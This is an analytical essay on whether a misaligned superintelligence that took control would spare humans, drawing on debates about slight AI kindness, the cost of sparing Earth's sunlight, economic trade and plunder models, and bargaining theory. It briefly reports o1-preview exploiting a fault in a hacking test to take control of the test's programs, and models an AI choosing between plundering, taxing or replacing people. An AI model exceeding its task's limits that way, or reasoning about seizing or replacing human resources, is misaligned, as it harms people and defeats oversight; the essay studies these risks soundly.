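In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano still said that billions of deaths in an AI takeover were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He thought people might die in the fighting, or several AIs that each cared slightly might fail to coordinate. Sparing humans might also take a surprising amount of resources. An AI might be spiteful, or want something that people would hate to give.

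### Kindness of the wrong kind

Soares called Christiano's slight preference *pseudokindness* because he thought "kindness" suggested too much. He agreed that existing humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he thought pseudokindness was too loosely defined to ensure this. An AI might grant people's wishes literally, so that only the most careful wishers stayed alive and well. It might satisfy a baby's preferences without ever letting the baby grow up. It might give teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they held at fifteen.

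He also doubted that humans are pseudokind. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. Human concern for other creatures is mixed with a wish to improve them. An AI's concern might be mixed with other wishes, and Soares expected most such mixtures to leave humans dead or unrecognisable.

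Christiano replied that when normal people try to help a creature and it plainly dislikes the help, they try something else. An AI can notice that people don't want to die without working out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Another participant added that an agent worried about ruining weaker beings could leave them alone. Soares was thinking of a less obvious failure, in which people agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

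Christiano seems to be right about survival, because the wish to stay alive is one of the easiest human preferences to detect. Soares's examples are more persuasive about what kind of life would follow. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking a misaligned AI would keep and warp existing humans instead of killing them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that kindness towards existing beings would survive long reflection, because a thoughtful agent might see no reason to favour the minds that happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones it could create. Christiano did not believe that humans would come to think this way, and Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) helps to explain why they might not. Clippy, an AI that wants only paperclips, would kill everyone. Carlsmith points out that, in theory, a utilitarian with enough power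 would too, because human bodies are an inefficient way of producing pleasure. For Carlsmith, being nice includes giving other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, so that the fact that someone doesn't want to die is itself a reason not to kill them.

To show how far this differs from liking what others do, Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding sect of people who fill their garages and gardens with paperclips. Tolerant neighbours leave them alone, even if they think it a waste of a garden. An AI with a similar attitude could leave humans on Earth even if it thought it had better uses for the planet. Carlsmith is describing human ethics, though, and does not claim that AIs would share it.

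If an AI can pick up a trillionth of human kindness, it might also pick up a trillionth of the human taste for power over others or for seeing enemies suffer. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* complained that people who expect AI to keep humans alive rarely mention fates worse than death. Christiano had acknowledged that an AI might have such preferences, but he was arguing only against the prediction that humans would die because the AI did not care either way.

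### The price of sunlight

That discussion concerned an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2024, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation he founded, republished as MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who think that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The cost of doing so is easy to estimate. Sunlight spreads over an imaginary sphere whose radius d is Earth's distance from the Sun, and Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of it. Earth's share of the light is therefore

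πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth's radius R is 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun d is 150 billion metres, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or a little under half a billionth. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could keep Earth lit by leaving that fraction of the enclosure open. It might also need to shield Earth from the collectors' waste heat.

Yudkowsky compared this with asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which is the same fraction. He expected Arnault to refuse. Some readers thought the comparison unfair. One commented on *The Sun is big* that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity. Another suggested imagining instead that Arnault had seized a company that used to earn its founder $77 a year, and that the founder was asking to keep the $77 to avoid starving. Humans would similarly be asking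 to keep their sunlight, which many people would find easier to grant than a request for a gift.

In an addendum to the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky said he meant only that a powerful agent won't give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. An AI that did want to keep people alive could do so even in a small solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people would need 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth now.

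Keeping people alive would take far less energy than leaving Earth's sunlight alone. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a trillionth of that is about 48 kilowatts per person. An AI that spent this much on humans could supply nearly 500 times the energy their bodies use, but it would have less than 1/400 of what it needed to leave Earth's sunlight alone. It might keep people alive in an artificial habitat while the planet froze. A commenter on *The Sun is big* warned about this gap between "caring a little" and "caring enough". Once an AI has taken Earth apart, even making air takes a lot of resources.

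The comparison changes if the AI can reach other stars. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of range. If each star gives off about as much light as the Sun, Earth's sunlight is less than one part in 10²⁸ of the total. Even a trillionth of the total is the output of 6 million stars, so an AI that cared about humans even slightly could easily leave them Earth and its sunlight.

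But an AI would not have those other stars at the beginning. As *On Eating the Sun* points out, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years of Earth. The next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. For its first few years in space, an AI would have to get all its resources from one solar system while it was trying to build and launch its probes. The main drawback of sparing humans may therefore be that it would delay those launches.

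### Delay, impatience and competition

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Over the long run, the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could reach. Saving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, though he still expects it to take less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only about a trillionth.

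A rough calculation supports him. Anything leaving Earth today could reach places up to about 16 billion light-years away, and each year of delay shortens that radius by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a month's delay loses 3 × (1/12) ÷ 16 billion of the reachable volume, or about 16 trillionths. Suppose an AI expands at almost the speed of light and values every part of that volume equally, whenever it gets there. It would wait about two days for humans if it were willing to give up a trillionth of the volume for them, and more than five years if it were willing to give up a billionth. Christiano similarly said that at a billionth he did not think humans had to die at all, whereas at a trillionth they might survive only as stored copies.

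An impatient AI could lose much more from the delay. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay would lose it nearly 1% of its total value. To accept that loss, it would have to be ten billion times kinder than an AI that would give up a trillionth. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also be less interested in taking over, and more willing to make deals with humans, because a takeover takes time too.

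In a multipolar world, an AI that paused for a month out of kindness might lose the Sun, and with it almost everything, to a competitor that did not pause. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing that none of them would touch Earth. Without such an agreement, one AI with no interest in humans could use up the sunlight that all the others would have spared. Competition might also make later generations of AIs care less about humans than earlier ones, if AIs keep building new AIs and those that devote nothing to humans gain more resources.

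To explain why an AI might want all the sunlight, Yudkowsky says in the MIRI essay that companies train AI systems to be persistent because persistent systems solve harder problems. In a 2024 hacking test, the program that OpenAI's model o1-preview had to break into failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault that let it control the test's programs, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it doesn't show a desire for unlimited energy. Some game-playing programs don't hurry to finish once they are sure of winning. But Yudkowsky and Greenblatt both note that easygoing AIs would not protect anyone if others were ambitious.

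A slightly kind AI might also never act on its kindness. A man who would rather not step on snails may still crush several because he doesn't look down. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI that is organising a huge industrial expansion anyway.

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, whether from their own regard for people or from dealings with other powerful agents. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%, so the chance that one exists and is enough is roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After allowing for stronger motives, AIs that actively want people dead, and killing during the takeover itself, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of complete extinction.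 He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, and with that figure in place of 85%, extinction becomes the likely result. The disagreement seems to be mostly about whether the motive would exist, since few people in the debate think that sparing humans would be much of a sacrifice for a patient AI.

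### Valued as relics, or cared for as ants

An AI could want humans to exist and still give their interests no weight. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted fascinating company could use the matter in human bodies to build more fascinating minds. An AI that cared about its own history could keep human brains in storage, or just a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living, which they do not consider a happy ending, an AI sells its record of Earth to distant aliens, who run copies of people for their own purposes.

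*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a milder outcome. Training on human writing, or partly successful alignment, might lead AIs to feel about humans the way humans would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People would not want the octopuses to die out if saving them took few resources. The octopuses could live reasonably well on what people allotted them, but they would have no control over the allotment. Some commenters on *The Sun is big* compared this to being a pet. One thought it obviously better to be a happy pet than dead, and another replied that human choices would then no longer affect where civilisation went.

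Much stronger concern might fail too, if the AI's understanding were far enough beyond ours. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer imagines humans somehow devoted to doing what ants want, and writes seven short memoirs for them. In one, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never think of studying disease, so they don't know what to do when the ants start dying in large numbers. In another, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they start farming them. They release the anteaters next to ant colonies and then spear them, sometimes too late to protect the ants.

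Restricting the humans to actions that ants could understand prevents the farms but causes other problems. The humans can identify a deadly fungus and steer infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to make an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand one. Many colonies collapse as a result. In a later memoir, the humans spread through the galaxy to defend the ants, but they treat the ant hill as sacred and never alter it, so the ants stay on Earth. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster.

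Ants have no opinion about near-light travel, and an ant that had one would be a very different animal. Conitzer therefore doubts that the council's question has an answer. In the sparing rule, these humans have a very high w but still can't measure h in a way that makes sense to ants. An AI that cared only slightly about humans would face the same difficulty and have less reason to work on it.

People have one advantage over ants in that they can say what they want. Conitzer accepts that if superintelligence turns out to be only somewhat beyond us, people could still usefully weigh in on its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this. He points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it. He concludes that many current alignment methods may suit weaker systems but fail for an AI as far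 beyond us as we are beyond ants.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has suggested building AI that cares about humans much more than a little. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he said that developers should give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He expected that attempts to keep smarter systems submissive would fail. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He thought that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they would not want their children to die. He said he did not know how to build such an instinct.

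Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and people in the position of babies would have little of either. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, preferred to aim for a cooperative relationship between humans and AIs. LeCun was more sympathetic, since he had long proposed building empathy into AI systems, but he also wanted to build in submission to humans.

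A baby influences its mother by crying, without understanding her plans, and she decides how to respond. If Hinton's idea worked, w would be very high, and humans would be much safer than under any of the tiny preferences that Christiano described, but they would still have to trust the AI's judgement about what was good for them. Maternal care in nature also has limits. A hamster may eat some of her litter when food is short, so an engineer who copied the instinct would have to leave out a good deal of it.

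### What current models choose when asked

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked existing language models questions about the value of human lives. They made the models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a set of values, one for each outcome, that best explained the choices. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, in that a larger model that usually preferred A to B and B to C was more likely to prefer A to C as well.

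Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between lives by varying the number of people in each outcome. OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved as if one Japanese life were worth roughly ten American ones. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium ran a similar test on newer models. Most of them valued lives unequally by race and sex, though xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to treating everyone the same.

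These results depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that small changes in a question's format could substantially change the values a model appeared to hold. They used the finding about lives in different countries as a case study. When they added a no-preference option, which the original test lacked, much of the apparent inequality disappeared. Someone who must choose between saving a stranger in Lagos and a stranger in Ohio, and slightly favours Lagos every time, will seem to have a strong preference even if he would have been happy to toss a coin.

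Even if we could reliably measure how an AI trades Japanese lives against American ones, we would learn little about whether humans would survive a superintelligence. That depends on how the AI values human lives against its other goals, such as acquiring energy or finishing its probes sooner. GPT-4o's apparent preference for its own wellbeing over an American's is more relevant, but the model was choosing between sentences and lost nothing either way. Companies also train their models to sound caring, so a caring answer may reflect a lasting concern for people or just a habit of giving answers that people like. A system with only the habit might stop acting as if it cared once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

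A superintelligence would probably also be a different system with different training, and it might revise whatever preferences it started with. The preferences that Christiano and Soares disagree about are so small that a survey would probably miss them. A model that would give up a trillionth of the reachable universe for humans might answer every question about human lives the same way as a model that would give up nothing.

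## Whether humans would have anything to trade, or would simply be taken from

An AI that gave humans no weight at all might still spare them if it got enough in return. This return is r in the sparing rule, w·h + r > c. A superintelligence might gain from trading with people even if it could do everything better than they could. In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo explained why a country that is worse at making everything can still trade profitably with one that is better.

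### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 machine parts or 100 meals in an hour, and a human can make one part or one meal. The AI doesn't eat, but it may have human technicians to feed. Making a meal takes the AI as long as making ten parts, but it takes the human only as long as making one. The human therefore has a *comparative advantage* in meals, which means he gives up fewer parts than the AI does to make a meal. If he trades the AI a meal for five parts, he ends the hour with five parts instead of one, and the AI gets a meal for five parts instead of giving up ten to make it itself.

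The AI will never pay more than ten parts, though, because at that price it might as well do the cooking itself. So the human can't earn more than ten parts an hour, however much he needs. Suppose he cooks and sleeps on land that the AI would rent for 12 parts an hour to put machines on. He can't match that offer even if he works 24 hours a day, so he loses the land and has nowhere to cook, even though he is still relatively better at cooking.

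The trade could end if dealing with the human cook takes even a little of the AI's time. An hour of his work saves the AI at most 36 seconds, so if ordering, inspecting and collecting the meal takes longer than that, the AI should cook the meal itself. An AI a million times faster than this one at both jobs would save at most 36 microseconds.

Comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food, as Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* likewise argues that the principle explains who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. The commenter adds that around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though they too have comparative advantages.

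Ricardo's argument also assumes that property is secure. It compares trading with not trading, and in both cases each side keeps whatever it doesn't sell. A party's *outside option* is what it can do if there is no agreement. In the example, the AI's outside option is to cook. An AI that can rob people has a better one, which is to take the meal without paying.

### Wages and the price of computing

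*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, including physical work by controlling machines, and the supply of computing keeps growing. In the long run, nobody in this economy earns more than the value of the computing it would take to replace them. If replacing a bookkeeper for an hour uses computing that could otherwise produce $4 worth of goods, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $4 an hour.

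Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which need not. In his model, computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, although Ricardo's example suggests they might leave some kinds entirely to humans. If human cooks supplied all the meals while the AI doubled its output of parts every year, meals would become scarcer relative to parts until cooking became worthwhile for the AI too. From then on, the AI's cost of making a meal would set the price, so a human cook would earn the full ten parts an hour but no more.

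Meanwhile, the rest of the economy would keep growing with the supply of computing, so human workers' share of income would shrink towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations per second. Eight billion human brains at 10¹⁸ operations per second each, the top of the range he uses, would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to that. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

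People could still live well on a tiny share of a huge economy. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before. He admits that this argument works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in such a zone would also need land, metals and energy, which AIs could use too. In a footnote he replies that people also own the land, so their combined income from land and labour would still rise. But a misaligned superintelligence might not respect their ownership.

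In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers would gain, even with humans in charge. They suggest that the owners of AI companies might acquire so much political power that workers would no longer be paid the value of what they add to output.

Barnett bases his own pessimism on scarcity. In a standard model of production, the wage is

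a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Mᵇ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, including AIs that can do whatever humans do, and M is the stock of machines and buildings. The exponents a and b describe how strongly output responds to L and M, and they add up to less than 1 if output also depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, for example, and AIs multiply the workforce by ten while everything else stays the same, the wage falls by 60%. If machines and buildings also increase tenfold, it falls by only about 20%, but if all three increase a millionfold, it falls by 75%.

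Better technology could raise A enough to make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He doubts it can forever, since even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below what keeps a person alive, because starvation reduces the number of workers. But AIs that need less energy than a person does could keep working for wages too low to keep a person alive. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

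He limits this forecast to wages and says that people might still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But each depends on someone respecting people's property, enforcing a law or caring what happens to them.

### What happened to the horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers to the recent past of horses. *Learning more from horse employment history*, a post on LessWrong, notes that horses had survived several earlier waves of technology. A horse towing a canal boat could pull about 50 times as much as a horse with a cart, but people began to ship far more goods, so canals did not make horses redundant. Railways nearly wiped out long-distance coaches. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses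 working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Cars and tractors could eventually do nearly everything horses did. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85%, although horses had not lost their comparative advantage. In the post's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's daily keep costs, the farmer is better off without the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't save most horses' jobs. One explanation in the comments is that stabling, vets and the farmer's own time did not get cheaper in the same way.

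*What about the horses* gives several reasons why people might do better than horses did. Engines were better than horses by roughly the same margin at every job, whereas AIs are likely to be much better than people at some jobs and only slightly better at others. Unlike horses, people can use new technology. They also own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make.

Commenters on the post were not convinced. If the machine is cheaper for every job, a buyer has no reason to care that it is cheaper by more in some jobs than in others. AI workers are also very easy to add. One commenter estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI one takes about 20 minutes. Ownership seems to be the best of the three reasons, since humans, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them. But pointing out how much property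 people have doesn't answer the worry that a misaligned superintelligence will take it.

Some horses did well after they stopped being useful. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only about 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly because they were fond of them. In terms of the sparing rule, r had fallen sharply, and the animals survived because of the farmers' w. The population presumably shrank mainly because farmers bred fewer foals.

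### Why we don't hire ants

When someone suggests that AIs might trade with people, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Grace thinks this is because people can't communicate with ants, which could otherwise do plenty of useful work. They could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks in walls and keep other insects off crops. She guesses that a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of sugar a day. People can't get these services by force, because killing the ants doesn't clean the floor.

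People can keep track of what they have agreed to, whereas an ant that understood an offer might forget it within five minutes. Some useful deals would not require people to understand the AI's more difficult ideas. If ants could understand that leaving a house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, they and the people living there could avoid a conflict. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's model could formalize this argument, because even a superintelligence has other things it could do with its time.

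However, people can't build ants. If engineers could make an ant-sized robot that cost less to run than the sugar and never wandered off, the cafeteria would buy the robots, even if the ants could talk to us. A superintelligence could probably build something better than people at almost any job it had been giving them. Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, and that humans will then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. But she argues that this might happen some time after AIs become very powerful, and that people might have a number of niche uses in between.

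People could always offer to get out of the way, which Grace counts as a service too. But an AI would give no more in return than the resources it would need to remove them by force. Her simplest example of a message worth sending to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you". Such a deal would leave both sides better off than a fight, as handing over a wallet does in a mugging.

### Thompson's four cases

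In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson asks how an AI would behave if it gave human welfare no weight and could steal. (He is not the Thompson who commented on Restrepo's paper.) The AI wants to make paperclips, but humans own the zinc it needs. Thompson first assumes that humans can punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step.

While people can still cut off the AI's electricity or computing, it will buy the zinc if it expects them to punish theft. They will punish theft only if they would lose less by doing so than by giving up the zinc. If they lose 10 from a theft and would lose 15 by punishing it, they will let it go, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Thompson finds this tolerable, because societies put up with some crime when stopping it would be too expensive. But an AI that understood people well could keep each theft small enough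 that they never found it worth responding.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival that takes less. To keep them, the AI takes only a moderate amount at a time. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if they can leave, if they can bring a rival something it wants, and if the AIs don't agree to all take the same amount.

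If the AIs do collude, or if one of them becomes far stronger than the rest, people are trapped with a monopolist. It can take everything at once or tax them indefinitely, and they have no moves at all in this version of the model. Four quantities determine what the AI does:

- S is what it gains by taking everything now.
- T is what it gets each period from a tax that leaves people enough reason to keep producing.
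- s is what it can take in each later period if it has already plundered them.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is its patience. A gain next period is worth δ times as much to it as the same gain now.

Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Plundering is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good as plundering when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI gets today by plundering. If S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 70, so δ must be at least 0.78. An AI with δ = 0.9 values taxing at 300 and plundering at 190, so it taxes.

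The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has a stake in his subjects' prosperity. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and need never die. He therefore warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some propose as a way to make them less interested in power, could make a powerful AI more likely to plunder. He also suggests that a patient AI might bind itself to a fixed tax rate, because people would then invest more and it would have more to tax.

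An AI's patience also depends on how secure it is. Suppose an AI cares about the future as much as the present, but has a one-in-four chance each period of losing its territory to a rival. It should act as if δ were 0.75, which in this example means plundering. Rivals can therefore endanger people who can't move, even though they can protect people who can.

Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. It will steal any surplus people produce. People can instead produce only what they need, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so it will pay if the zinc it will receive later is worth more to it than whatever it could get now by ignoring people. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

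Thompson says that humans do worse in each case than in the one before, but this doesn't fit his payoffs. People get the full benefit of a sale if the AI pays in advance, whereas the taxing monopolist gives them nothing in return for their zinc. They do better when paid in advance because they can refuse to work. The AI in this last game can steal, trade or ignore people, but it can't force them to dig by threatening to hurt them. In his conclusion, Thompson raises the possibility that an AI would enslave people, and he thinks his framework can accommodate it. Perhaps it can, since a slave owner has some reason to keep his slaves alive, but enslaved people would have lost the power to refuse, which is why payment in advance worked.

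### When patience works against people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient. This conclusion depends on what people produce remaining useful to the AI, which Thompson defends in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, it might do better to leave zinc to them and use its processing power for interstellar engineering. But people also take up land and use energy and metals, and the AI might get more from those resources if people weren't there.

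His monopolist can't replace people. The model can be extended to allow this, again with invented numbers. Suppose that the AI can clear people off their land, earn nothing for one period while it installs machines, and then earn K in every later period from the same resources. This plan is worth δK/(1 − δ). Taxing is worth T/(1 − δ), so the AI prefers replacement when

δK > T

With T = 30 and K = 40, the AI prefers replacing people to taxing them at any δ above 0.75. A more patient AI cares less about the period in which it earns nothing, so patience now makes it more inclined to replace people. The table gives the value of each plan to the AI, with S = 100 and s = 10 as before.

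| Patience (δ) | Plunder | Tax | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123 | 100 | 93 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 300 | 360 |

At K = 40, taxing people is never the AI's best plan. The AI plunders them if it is impatient and replaces them if it is patient. If K were 35, the AI would tax people when δ was between about 0.78 and 0.86, but a more patient AI would still replace them. Thompson's result holds for every sufficiently patient AI only if K is at most T.

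The extension assumes that the AI gains nothing while it removes people, which makes replacement less attractive. If the AI could seize their wealth in the process, replacement would yield 100 in the first period and 40 in each later one, compared with 30 per period from taxation. The AI would then prefer replacement however patient it was.

However, the AI might need much longer than one period to build its machines. If it had to wait ten periods before earning anything, it would prefer replacement to taxation only at a δ above about 0.97. But it could keep taxing at least some people while it built the machines. Many American farmers kept their horses or mules as they adopted tractors. In 1940, 19% of farms had both tractors and horses or mules, and only 5% had tractors alone.

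In the sparing rule, T corresponds to r and δK to c. An AI with a slight regard for humans might keep them if K was only a little higher than T. An AI with no regard for them would not, and rival AIs might not help them either, since an AI that could earn more from empty land would have no reason to take in refugees.

Thompson also discusses an AI that harms people as a side effect of its activities, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, if the terms were cheap enough to define and enforce, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to pay. But an AI that can replace everything people make may not want anything they could offer.

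Thompson's model probably fits best while AIs still depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. In their commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that hiring people would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. The estimate covers ordinary firms, and a superintelligence might cut costs much faster.

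How abruptly this period would end depends on what was holding automation back. In Restrepo's model, if computing is scarce, wages adjust gradually as more of it becomes available. If the obstacle is that nobody knows how to automate a job, then once someone works it out, the wages of people who can do only that job drop at once to the cost of the computing that replaces them. People who had relied on such a job for leverage with a superintelligence would lose that leverage just as suddenly, and would need some other way to enforce any promise it had made them.

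## Whether human interests would count when superintelligences bargain with one another

Two superintelligences that want the same land and energy can fight over them or agree on how to divide them. People living on the land will care a great deal about the agreement but may have no part in making it. In most bargaining theory, a party's share depends on its outside option (what it gets without a deal) and on how much the others gain by including it. Its needs affect its share only if they change one of these.

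Suppose an AI and a group of people can produce 100 units a year by working together. Without a deal, the AI would produce 90 and the people 4, so cooperating adds 6. If they split this gain equally, which is a common assumption, the people end up with 7 and the AI with 93. If the AI improves until it can produce 95 alone, cooperating adds only 1 and the people get 4.5. Alternatively, the AI could keep producing 90 alone but cut off the people's water, so that they produce nothing without a deal. Cooperating then adds 10, but the people get only 5 because they start from zero. The AI raises its own share from 93 to 95 by making the people worse off without a deal.

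### What people add to a coalition

With three or more parties, subgroups can make deals and leave the others out. In 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the proceeds that takes this into account. A party's *Shapley value* is its marginal contribution, the amount by which the total rises when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the parties could join.

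Suppose two superintelligences produce 100 together and nothing separately, and humans are the third party. Each party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total across the six orders in which the three could join. If humans add nothing to any coalition, their value is 0 and the AIs get 50 each. If humans add 6 to any coalition and can also produce 6 alone, their value is 6, so they gain nothing by dealing with the AIs.

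In an intermediate case, humans are useful only in combination with an AI. Suppose they add 6 only when both AIs have already joined. Humans join last in two of the six possible orders, so their average contribution is 6 × 2/6 = 2.

| When humans add 6 | Humans' Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| Only if both AIs take part | 2 |
| If at least one AI takes part | 4 |
| Always, even alone | 6 |

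A weak party can do much better than this if the strong ones are evenly matched. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each have 49% of the world's military power and humans have 2%, and any coalition with more than half can decide who gets the 100. Any two parties can form a majority and no party has one alone, so each has a Shapley value of 33.3. If A then grows to 51% and B shrinks to 47%, A can decide everything alone and the humans' value falls to 0, even though they still have 2% of the power.

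The Shapley value is a standard of fair division, and real bargainers may not follow it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two players could settle the division. Everyone had the same power, so each player's Shapley value was 4 points. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human. They were in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the others, but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms when they were included. Telling players that the AI was acting for a human made little difference. If AIs had a similar preference for one another, humans could get less than their Shapley value, but we can't infer from this experiment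 whether they would, since no AI took part.

The amount humans add also depends on what the AIs can take without their consent. Suppose 40 of the 100 units come from land that humans own. If their property is secure, A and B can produce only 60 without them, so humans add 40 once both AIs have joined, and their Shapley value is about 13. If the AIs can seize the land with 3 units' worth of effort, they can get 97 without anyone's consent. Humans then add only the 3 units that the AIs save by not having to seize the land, and their Shapley value falls to 1.

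### The bargaining model of war

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* studies this situation with a model that the political scientist James Fearon applied to human wars in 1995. Two sides want the same resources, and the winner of a war gets everything except what the fighting destroys. If the sides are evenly matched and fighting would destroy 20%, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% from a war. A peaceful split that gives each side more than 40% is therefore better for both. Because war always destroys something, some peaceful split is better for both sides as long as they agree on the odds.

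If an AI wins with probability p and a war destroys a fraction d of the stake, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI. It won't accept less than that in a deal, so humans can keep at most

1 − p(1 − d)

When p is close to 1, this is nearly the same as 1 − p + d. At p = 0.99 and d = 0.02, humans can keep at most about 3%. One percentage point comes from the chance that the AI would lose, and the other two from the damage it would avoid. Humans can expect about 1% from fighting, so a deal could leave them anywhere between 1% and 3%. This AI has w = 0 in the sparing rule, w·h + r > c, so it leaves humans their share, c, only while c is smaller than r, the 3% it saves by not fighting.

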